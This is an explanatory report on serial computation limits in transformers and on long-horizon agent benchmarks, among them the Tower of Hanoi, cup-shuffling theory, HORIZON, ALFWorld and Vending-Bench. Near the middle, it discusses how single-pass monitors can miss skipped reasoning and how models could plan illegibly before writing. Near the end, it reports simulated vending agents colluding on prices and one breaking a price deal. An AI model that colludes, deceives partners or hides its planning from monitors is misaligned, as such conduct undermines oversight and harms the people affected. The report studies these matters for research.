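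The disks have to be moved in order, but the moves can all be decided at once, because the position before each move can be computed from the move's number. MAKER's subtasks could therefore all have started together. Meyerson and colleagues used this property to measure error rates, sending out thousands of moves from the middle of the solution in one batch. In the full run, however, each move waited for the one before. The span of executing the puzzle is 1,048,575 moves, but the irreducible chain for writing out the solution is only a few steps of arithmetic, and with a program the interaction depth is one turn.

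This shortcut could have made MAKER faster, but MAKER's reliability did not depend on it. The MD5 computation that Pai and Xian gave to a model has no such shortcut, but like the Tower of Hanoi, it has a compact state and fixed rules. Voting on every step should work there too, if the model gets each step right more often than not.

### Real tasks with and without these properties

Some office work is similar. A clerk who posts payments to an account needs only the current balance, the next payment and the rules. Meyerson and colleagues mention processing a country's tax returns, which is easier in one respect because most returns don't depend on one another. Correct answers in such work are usually identical, so a program can count the votes.

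Debugging an unfamiliar program differs from the Tower of Hanoi because nobody can supply the steps in advance and the state includes everything the agent has tried. A summary of those attempts may leave out a detail that later matters. Two good repairs may also look nothing alike, so voting requires a way to recognise that they are equivalent. Research has the same difficulties, and it may take months to find out that a step was wrong.

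Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and not what they call insight, which is coming up with plans and strategies. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini split up multiplication problems itself and voted on how to split them as well as on the answers. It scored 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favourable case, though, since schoolbooks explain how to split it up.

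They also argue that small steps are safer, because a call that sees only one step is easier to confine and audit, and separate calls have little opportunity to collude. This argument covers only the individual calls. A model that sees one move of a harmful plan cannot tell that the plan is harmful, so someone still has to check the whole plan.

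## Tracking shuffled objects with and without written notes

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, are in a row. Swapping the first and third cups, then the second and third, then the third and fifth turns ABCDE into CBADE, then CABDE, then CAEDB. The task is to say where each cup is after a hundred such swaps. Each swap is easy, and the cups are always in one of 120 arrangements. A person could keep track by writing down the new arrangement each time, but would find it much harder to hear all hundred swaps and answer immediately without notes.

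In the Tower of Hanoi, MAKER gave each call the current position in writing. Theorists have studied what a language model can do without such notes, and their standard example is tracking shuffled objects.

### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these lists one after another. Within a layer, all positions simultaneously combine their own numbers with information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A small model may have 32 layers and a larger one 80, but a given model uses the same number for a prompt of fifty tokens as for one of fifty thousand. A longer input therefore increases the total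 computation in a pass but not the number of steps that must run in order.

Theorists study what such a machine can compute by comparing it with a circuit, a network of gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The number of gates corresponds to the work, and the depth, the length of the longest path through the gates, corresponds to the span. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. These gates may take any number of inputs, and some compute whether most of their inputs are ones. In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

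Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, each layer consists of sums, products and comparisons, and a few levels of gates can compute all of these. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0, so the theorem does not rule out computing running totals in one pass.

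The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a particular model may still solve a hard problem up to some length. It also does not cover models that read their own earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have a similar weakness, and parallelism makes it practical to train very large models.

### Why five cups

In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC1, so a circuit of fixed depth can translate any problem in NC1 into this one. If TC0 contained this problem, it would therefore contain all of NC1.

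The proof builds logic gates out of shuffles. In a common version, which *Word problems and embedding-obstructions in cellular automata groups on groups* (2025) mentions, the shuffles are rotations of three cups. One input rotates the cups in places 1, 2 and 3 if it is true and does nothing if it is false. Another does the same for places 3, 4 and 5. An AND gate consists of the first shuffle, then the second, then the reverse of the first, then the reverse of the second. If both inputs are true, this sequence rotates the cups in places 2, 3 and 5. Otherwise, the shuffles cancel and the cups end where they began. Because the result is again either a rotation of three cups or no change, it can serve as an input to another gate. Each level of AND gates multiplies the number of shuffles by four, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a sequence of about *n*² shuffles.

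This construction fails with four cups because the shuffles cancel out for every input after at most three levels of nesting. The four-cup problem is in TC0.

A single pass cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still open whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

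The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares tracking shuffled cups to interpreting ordinary phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation roughly rearranges the people the phrase could refer to.

### How many shuffles fit into one pass

A solver can combine shuffles in pairs, as with the running totals, so a hundred shuffles don't need a hundred sequential steps. The shortest possible chain of dependent steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. Any fixed number of layers will eventually be too few as shuffles are added, but a few more layers are enough to track many more shuffles.

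In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that 4 × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track *n* shuffles, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.) Making a model wider, with longer lists of numbers at each position, helps far less, because at a fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length to keep up with longer inputs.

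Their experiments agree with this pattern. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles of five objects and recorded how many shuffles each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. The best-fit line implies about 23 shuffles for six layers and about 310 for 24 layers. Doubling the number of shuffles required 4.8 more layers. At six layers, by contrast, each doubling of the model's width added only about seven shuffles.

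In *Ceiling of a Task*, the models of He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They needed fewer layers than Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives. This is possible because the formula describes one construction that works, and a trained model can find another that uses fewer layers. The eight-layer model tracked far more shuffles than it has layers, so it must be combining many of them in parallel.

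Checking whether a road map connects two towns also takes logarithmic depth. The solver finds every pair of towns within two roads of each other in the first round, within four in the second, and within eight in the third. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that 32 layers suffice for 128 towns and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, and they call the second limit practically unbounded. However, their construction needs an extra token for every combination of three towns, or about two million tokens for 128 towns and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. The work therefore becomes prohibitive long before depth becomes the limit.

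### Writing the arrangement down

Each token a transformer writes becomes part of the input to its next pass. A model that writes down the cups' arrangement after each swap only has to do one easy step at a time, and its chain of steps can be as long as its text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens. In the construction, each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens and combining them. This takes the same few layers however deep the gate is in the circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps may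 grow as any fixed power of the input length.

Very short notes add little to what a transformer can compute. Suppose a model's notes consist of ten binary digits. A circuit could try all 1,024 possible notes at once, find the one the model would have written, and use the answer that follows from it. This circuit would be larger but hardly any deeper than one for a model without notes. For the same reason, notes whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length leave a transformer within TC0.

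In the experiments of Li and colleagues, small transformers without notes scored about 20% on shuffles of five objects, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Only models that wrote out partial results did well. Experiments by He and colleagues then tested whether the content of the notes mattered. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. Models trained to write down every intermediate arrangement were always right, even in the longest test, which had 128 shuffles. When the experimenters replaced the finished notes with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

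The theory does not predict some of the other results. Models trained to write the arrangement only after every few shuffles never did better than guessing, even though a four-layer model could track about 30 shuffles without notes. A note every few shuffles should have been enough, so the training must have failed to find a solution that exists. Tracking a different set of 60 rearrangements is a problem within TC0, yet models without notes reached only 25% accuracy on long inputs.

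He et al. also gave the 60-arrangement problem to Qwen3 models in ordinary language, as rotations of an object. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3%, even with four rotations. The limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass can hardly be the reason, because a two-layer transformer trained for the task can track eight rotations, and the Qwen3 models did just as badly on sets of rotations within TC0. Written reasoning helped, but Qwen3-32B was still right only 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight, and no model exceeded 7.5% beyond eight.

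Removing the reasoning of four open-weight models lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points, though nobody knows how much of this mathematics a model can do in a single pass. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were mostly reading off an answer already in the text. On one test, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems with only the first half of its reasoning, and that half already contained the answer to 38% of them.

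### Loops, recurrent networks and the Serial Scaling Hypothesis

A model can also gain depth without writing by passing its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. For the cups and the road map, the number of repetitions only has to grow with the logarithm of the input size, while written notes have to grow faster. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), this kind of model, called a looped transformer, can do everything deterministic written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds.

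Looping a trained model more times does not always help. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studied networks that were trained on the connectivity problem and then looped more times than in training. The networks gave fully correct answers only within a limited range of loop counts.

Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a stored state. They can track shuffles of any length in principle, but training them is slow because they have to process each text in order. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, avoid this by using an update simple enough to compute in parallel. Because of this simplicity, the common "diagonal" kind, in which each stored number changes independently of the others, cannot track five cups, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space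 Models* (2025) proposes a richer update intended to restore this ability.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) draw on these results to propose that progress in reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems will require more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They complain that researchers usually report computation as a single number, which doesn't distinguish wide calculations from deep ones. In this report's terms, that number measures the work but not the span.

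Liu and colleagues define "inherently serial" more strictly than He and colleagues do. He and colleagues count the five cups as serial because no fixed depth is enough. Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if a depth that grows as some power of the logarithm of the input size is enough, so they would count the cups as parallel. Their first example of a serial problem is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which eight fixed rules set each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A fast parallel method for predicting a cell many rows later would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Theorists think this is very unlikely but have not proved it impossible.

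Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the hypothesis. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and most cases in practice may have shortcuts. An approximate answer may also need far fewer steps than an exact one. They list mathematical questions among serial problems, but this does not establish that a typical question has a long irreducible chain of steps.

They also argue that diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole output, remain limited to TC0 no matter how many refinements they make. But He and colleagues argue that when diffusion models generate text, their drafts can serve the same purpose as written reasoning if the number of drafts grows with the input.

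### Files, tests and summaries

An agent can also keep notes outside its own reasoning. It can save the cups' arrangement to a file after every hundred swaps and resume from there in a later session. Or it can use a short program for the whole calculation, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

In a software project, version control keeps exact copies of earlier states of the code. If an agent saves a copy every ten steps and finds at step 45 that something broke at step 43, it can go back to step 40 instead of starting again. A test suite checks directly whether a function still works, so the agent does not have to remember every change that might have affected it. These tools let an agent stop in the middle of the irreducible chain, check the state and continue, but they don't shorten the chain.

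A long run eventually fills the model's context, and many harnesses then replace the earlier text with a summary. In the cup task, "the order after swap 400 is CAEDB" keeps everything that later steps need. A summary that reports only progress, such as "Swaps 1 to 400 completed successfully", loses the order.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in video prediction. If a model has a complete record of every object's position and motion, predicting the next frame takes little computation. If it loses track of an object that has gone out of view, it has to replay the motion from the last reliable observation. An agent with a poor summary has the same problem, but it may not notice that anything is missing. The danger is greater in debugging than with the cups, because the cups' whole state fits in five letters.

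### The Deterministic Horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to determine how soon an agent should hand a calculation to a tool. They tested twelve models on eight kinds of task. In the main task, a model has to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 objects into a given order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. The model writes the arrangement after each swap, and its answer counts as correct only if its swaps produce the given order.

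GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at 10 swaps, 34% at 30 and fewer than 10% beyond 50. Guo and colleagues call the length at which a model's accuracy falls to 50% its deterministic horizon, which was between 19 and 31 swaps for the twelve models. On puzzles of more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with a solver program.

Other kinds of help raised accuracy only slightly. Telling the models how many swaps the solution needed added 4 to 7 percentage points, and encouraging them to reason longer added about one. Training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 worked solutions also added about one point. Guo and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes the limit. They argue that as the text grows, the model's attention spreads over more of it and each step becomes less reliable.

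The decline was somewhat steeper than a constant error rate would produce. At a constant rate, GPT-4o would fall from 50% at 22 swaps to about 39% at 30 and 21% at 50, but it scored lower at both lengths. This is consistent with errors becoming more frequent later in a run, but longer puzzles also had more objects, which makes every step harder. Guo and colleagues reply that two other tasks, in which the state did not grow with length, gave horizons in the same range.

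The evidence for a limit in the architecture is weaker. By the study's own estimate, the spreading of attention it measured explains only about 11% of the rise in errors. In work by He and colleagues, small transformers tracked 128 shuffles without a mistake when they wrote down each arrangement. GPT-5 kept a running total over more than 2,000 words. These tasks have smaller states than an arrangement of 16 objects, but the results show that transformers have no general limit of 31 exact steps. The training experiment used only one small model, and the newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

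The main task also requires more than keeping track, because the models had to find the swaps themselves. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target would have been enough, but the prompt did not include this rule. The number of swaps also overstates the length of the chain, because separate pairs can swap at the same time. A standard sorting method puts 16 objects in order in at most 16 rounds, so even a puzzle of 60 swaps has a chain of no more than 16 steps.

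The comparison favors tools because the solver returned the entire solution, and the model only had to call it and copy the result. The remaining failures came from mistakes in these two steps. The study also found similar horizons on selected bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. It included only bugs with predictable execution and a known correct trace, so it gives little guidance for ordinary debugging, where no exact solver exists.

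In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the solver did better than the model's own reasoning at every length tested, so the data do not support a threshold for when an AI should stop reasoning and delegate, although the paper's lay summary gives one of 19 to 31 steps. For 95% reliability, GPT-4o's horizon on the fitted curve is only two or three swaps. An agent should use an exact tool whenever one is available and takes little compute.

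### What the limit on a single pass covers

The theorems limit any system that has to answer in one pass, including some that people might use to supervise agents. They don't imply that agents fail after some number of steps. An agent that can write and read notes can take as many passes as its budget allows, and its practical limits are the accuracy of each step and the quality of its notes.

He et al. discuss monitors that read a model's reasoning and grade it in a single pass. Such a monitor can check a long chain if every step follows from the few before it, because it can check all the steps at once. If the reasoning skips a long serial calculation, the monitor has to do that calculation itself to verify the missing part, and one pass may be too shallow for that.

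The theory also gives some support to the hope that reading a model's reasoning will reveal its plans, because a calculation too deep for one pass has to leave intermediate results in the text or somewhere else that later passes can read. But those results could be misleading or even illegible to a person. And if eight layers can track 110 shuffles, a model with many more layers could do a lot of planning before writing anything.

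## Household, web and shop tasks whose later steps rely on earlier ones

Suppose an agent has to find a file in an archive where each record gives only the name of the next record to open, and the file comes after 200 records. Each step depends only on the name the agent has just read, so the chain is 200 steps long but the dependency distance is only one. If the agent misreads a name at record 40, it opens the wrong record and follows the names from there, so the error carries through every later step even though each one looks normal.

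Suppose an agent handles the replies to a dinner invitation. At step 3 it reads that a guest has a nut allergy, and at step 200, after dealing with other guests, it orders that guest's dessert. The chain has only two steps, but they are 197 steps apart. By step 200 the agent may have forgotten the allergy or overwritten its record of it, for example by changing the wrong entry when another guest with the same surname wrote that he could eat anything.

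A note in a file helps with the allergy but not with the archive search, where it would faithfully preserve the wrong name.

### Chains that need only the last result

Mittal, who tested older models on account balances, also gave them a task like the archive search. The agent had to follow a hidden chain to its end by inspecting one node at a time. Each node showed only the next one, so the interaction depth grew with every hop. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two hops, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 100% with four hops to 67% with eight and 27% with 16.

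The percentages are consistent with about 15 attempts per model at each length, so small differences mean little. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, did better with 16 hops than with four. The overall decline is much too large to be chance, but formatting errors may explain some of it. In 21% of all runs, the model wrote at least one reply that the harness could not parse as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs.

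Two of Mittal's other tasks allow a rough comparison of the two failures. In one, the model had to report the final value of a variable after a series of reassignments and distractions. In the other, it had to apply a series of edits to a short string, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it. As the tasks got longer, the strongest models' success fell slowly on the variable task and quickly on the string task. This suggests that carrying errors forward was the bigger problem, although editing individual letters is awkward for models that read text in larger pieces.

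### How HORIZON makes tasks longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, HORIZON, to find where and why agents fail as tasks grow. Its basic measure is a task's intrinsic horizon, *H*∗, the fewest actions the best possible agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions a real agent takes. The measure is close to total work, because eight actions in a fixed order and eight unrelated actions have the same *H*∗.

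Another measure, compositional depth (*s*), is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A plain sequence has a depth of one. An instruction such as "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of three.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent cannot skip, such as permission checks before it changes a file, or extra filters in a database query. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one instruction, so *H*∗ becomes the sum of the parts plus some overhead for switching between them. In one web task, the agent must find three answers that don't depend on each other: what customers think of a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost, and what the latest pending order cost.

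Wang and colleagues recommend depth extension for operating systems and databases, and breadth extension for websites and robot arms, so any difference between the methods could come from the environments, such as a command line versus a website. Applying both methods to the same tasks would have shown whether added dependency hurts performance more than added work. The meaning of *s* also shifts. A plain sequence has a depth of one by definition, but in the results *s* is the number of subtasks, so three unrelated questions count as three. The benchmark does not separate dependency from length, and it does not vary dependency distance.

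Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks, for over 3,100 runs in total. In each domain, success dropped sharply at some point instead of declining evenly. On websites, the drop came when tasks were only slightly longer, while on operating systems and databases the agents maintained moderate success on longer tasks. The web result suggests that agents can fail on bundles of unrelated tasks, even without a long chain of dependent steps. However, the bundles consisted of tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so success would have dropped somewhat even if the agents had just repeated the original tasks.

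With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. If the longer levels had joined two, three and four independent tasks, each with a 92.6% chance of success, GPT-5-mini would have scored about 86%, 79% and 74%. The parts may have interfered with one another, as when an arm displaces one object while stacking others. But the agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not notice and correct a mishap. These results therefore concern planning without feedback. The sample also appears small, as the percentages are consistent with only nine tasks per level, each run three times.

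Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures into seven types. In what they call history error accumulation, an error affects later steps. For example, an agent leaves deleted records in a database table, and the records carry over into every later table. In catastrophic forgetting, an agent stops applying information that is still in its context, such as a shopper's request for new products only. In memory limitation, the information has dropped out of the context. The other types are planning errors, false assumptions, misunderstood instructions, and problems with the environment, such as a page that failed to load.

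Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures, so lost facts explain only a minority of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but their main breakdown is by domain, not length. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. On 40 failed runs, two experts' labels had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84.

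### Two pencils in a drawer or a hot mug on a table

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared independent and ordered subgoals within a single environment, ALFWorld. This is a text simulation of a household, where an agent uses commands such as "go to" and "take". In some tasks, the agent must put two objects in the same place, such as two pencils in a drawer, and either can go first. In others, it must wash, heat or cool an object before putting it in a certain place.

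The study tested three "decision models", which choose from a list of options and give each option a probability instead of writing text. It also tested general models on the same questions with their reasoning switched off. It tested one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Two objects, either order | Clean, then place | Heat, then place | Cool, then place |
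|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 70.8 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 18.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering in text | 79.2 | 22.2 | 31.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from label probabilities | 75.0 | 33.3 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

JEV's percentages correspond to 17 of 24 tasks with independent subgoals and 10 of 68 with ordered ones. The number of commands is unlikely to explain the gap, since an agent that knows where everything is needs about eight commands to move two pencils and about six to heat a mug and put it on a table.

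In many failures, the agent put a mug down on the table before heating it. Liu and colleagues collected 116 moments like this and asked each model to choose again with the table removed from the goal. JEV's probability of choosing a step towards cleaning, heating or cooling the object rose from 14.6% to 77.6%. JEV could identify the necessary step, but it tended to choose the easier subgoal of putting the object down when the goal mentioned the table.

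A hint to consider possible dependencies among the requirements changed success by only −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. A hint with a worked example about a mug helped some models more. It raised success from 20.8% to 32.1% for GPT Decisions and from 46.6% to 58.6% for Qwen3.8-27B answering in text. JEV improved only from 19.0% to 24.1%, and Decider v1.2 got slightly worse.

The difficulty here is planning depth, not dependency distance. The goal stays in the prompt, so the model has nothing to remember, but it has to see that putting the mug down now will leave the task unfinished. Written reasoning probably helps a lot with this. A related study, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), tested models on 644 single decisions from ALFWorld. GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning, chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for JEV.

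Training also helps. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with JEV as its teacher. After each attempt, JEV scored whether each action had helped. The trained model completed 86.8% of the ordered tasks, far more than its teacher. These short orderings are evidently easy to learn when the teacher's scores take into account how each attempt turned out.

### Facts learned early and needed late

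Very few experiments vary dependency distance while holding the number of steps fixed. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The experimenters planted facts during long sessions of programming tasks and asked the agents about them later. Some facts survived only in the conversation, because the test program wrote a random code to a file, asked the agent to print it, and then deleted the file. The question came 3, 10, 25, 50 or 90 turns later, or up to 200 turns later in the longest session, which had 212 turns. Each of the main sessions included all five distances from 3 to 90, so comparing distances within a session holds its length fixed.

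Distance made no visible difference, because the agents recalled almost everything. All seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored at or near perfect. When Busch and colleagues compared four harnesses, the agents lost only one planted fact across all the sessions. Several models had replaced much of their history with their own summaries, so those summaries must have kept the facts.

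But a direct question makes recall easier, because it tells the agent which fact it needs. An agent ordering dessert has to remember any allergies without being asked about them. Busch and colleagues also gave standing instructions, such as ending every reply with a certain code, which the agent had to remember unprompted. Six of the seven models followed these in over 99% of replies in the ordinary sessions. In sessions with harder tasks, the rate ranged from 74% to 99%, depending on the model and harness. Busch and colleagues cite another study in which shortening the history preserved side constraints only about 17% of the time.

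The models differed more on multi-step scientific programming problems, where later steps call functions from earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 76 of 80 steps with its full history and 71 when it managed its own context. A difference of five steps over three sessions is too small to show that the summaries hurt its performance, but an agent that has to build on an earlier result must do more than repeat a fact.

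In ALFWorld, Li and colleagues placed up to 15 irrelevant steps between a decisive observation and the decision that relied on it. No competent model lost more than three percentage points. The models did need the history, since JEV's accuracy fell from 87% to 14% without it. If the irrelevant steps also made the history longer, that should have lowered accuracy further, so the small losses are fairly good evidence that distance alone did little harm over this range.

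Searching for an object was harder. JEV's accuracy in situations that still called for a search fell from 72% to 48% once the history exceeded seven steps. A searching agent has to keep track of a growing list of places it has already checked, rather than recall one old fact.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when a decision required several facts. They gave the models an ordered list of rules and a history that established eight facts, four of which mattered. JEV reported the relevant facts almost perfectly when asked about them one at a time, and it always chose the right action when it saw the facts without the history. From the history alone, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the prompt raised this to 97%. Moving the relevant evidence to the end of the history improved accuracy by about eight percentage points, so the position of evidence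 can matter when an agent has to combine several facts.

These results mostly come from fast models that answer without written reasoning, and every decision was a single choice based on a recorded history. They do not show how an agent's own mistakes would build up during a run.

A method from *When to Use Subagents* (2026) could measure dependency distance in ordinary runs. For every pair of steps, it assesses whether the run would later fail or need a retry if the earlier step's output were missing. The answers form a grid. Marks far from the diagonal are long-distance dependencies, and the longest path through the marks is the chain that the agent followed. Researchers could use these grids to pick real tasks with equal numbers of steps but different dependency distances, and test agents on them.

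### Where errors enter failed runs

Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind HORIZON, annotated 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. These runs also contain more errors passed along to later steps than forgotten facts. The failure began with a wrong decision despite adequate information in 42% of the runs, an invented fact or result in 26%, and a misread or dropped observation in 11%.

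After that, the error was hard to remove. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong belief or plan, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error, and the problem then came back in another form. Restoring a saved copy from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

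Symptoms appear late in the study largely because Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the moment when the agents deliver the wrong final answer or the run ends. The long gap before the symptom therefore shows how long errors went uncorrected, not how long they were invisible. The errors' early starting points are more informative. In 59% of the 88 runs that people had also labelled, the starting point was within one step of the step those people blamed.

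Some failures in the source data had causes outside the agents. The model provider's content filter crashed 26 of the 58 runs of one system, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

Running a vending machine involves both kinds of dependency. Each day's stock and cash depend on the day before, and an agent that forgets last week's order may buy the same goods twice. Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) with very simple subtasks, so that failures over a long run would reveal a loss of coherence rather than a lack of skill. Some runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini earned more than the human baseline. But according to Wang and colleagues, every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or repeated itself.

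Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, which lasts a simulated year and averages the final bank balance over five runs. This version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The harness trims the context at 69,000 tokens, so the agent has to keep older information in its notes and reminders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first in that summary, with $7,204.

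The most recent reported result is from August 2026, in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. The models soon began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

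This balance is not comparable with balances from machines run alone. Even among solo runs, a higher balance does not necessarily mean a better memory, because an agent can also earn more by bargaining harder with suppliers. The changes in version 2 make the test more realistic but less useful for isolating coherence over a long run of simple decisions.

*AutoVend* (2026) compares five language-model agents with a program that follows fixed inventory rules. The task is to manage 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, with shared stock and a delay before each delivery. Four of the five agents did worse than the program. Such a program typically uses only the stock, recent sales and outstanding orders, and seldom plans beyond the next few deliveries. This suggests that the agents did worse mainly because they failed to keep a few figures up to date and act on them consistently each day, and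 less because they lacked long-range planning.

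## One agent against many on the same tasks

A team of agents should beat a single agent on a decomposable task, because the team can finish sooner and each member has less to remember. The team should do no better than a single agent on a chain, where each step depends on the one before it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with many on the same tasks, using 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (This is a different group from the one that trained models on Sudoku.)

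### Five structures on six benchmarks

The simplest structure was a single agent. In an independent team, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator handed out subtasks and checked the results. In a decentralized team, the members debated over several rounds. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct contact between members.

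Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same prompts, tools and total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed by three of the structures.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior analyst's questions about companies | 35 | 55 | 63 |
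| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| WorkBench | Office jobs with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34 | 35 | 28 |

On Finance-Agent, every kind of team beat the single agent, and the centralized team did 81% better. One member could read the regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

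The theory of work and span explains why a team can't finish a chain of dependent steps faster than one agent, but not why teams on PlanCraft succeeded only about half as often. The loss must come from dividing the task at all. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everybody could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team would have lost little if the coordinator had given the whole job to one member. The chain was only three steps long, so the result shows the harm of splitting a short task needlessly but is little evidence about long chains.

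The budget control is less strict than it sounds. Kim and colleagues report that all systems used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt on average. But hybrid teams succeeded nearly as often as single agents overall (45% against 47%) with only a fifth as many successes per token, so they used almost five times as many tokens. The matched figure may leave out some of the text agents exchange. If teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are even worse than they look, and some of the gain on Finance-Agent may come from extra computation.

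Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by 4.4. These factors measure the extra work that poor coordination caused within a run, not how often tasks failed. The teams' share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

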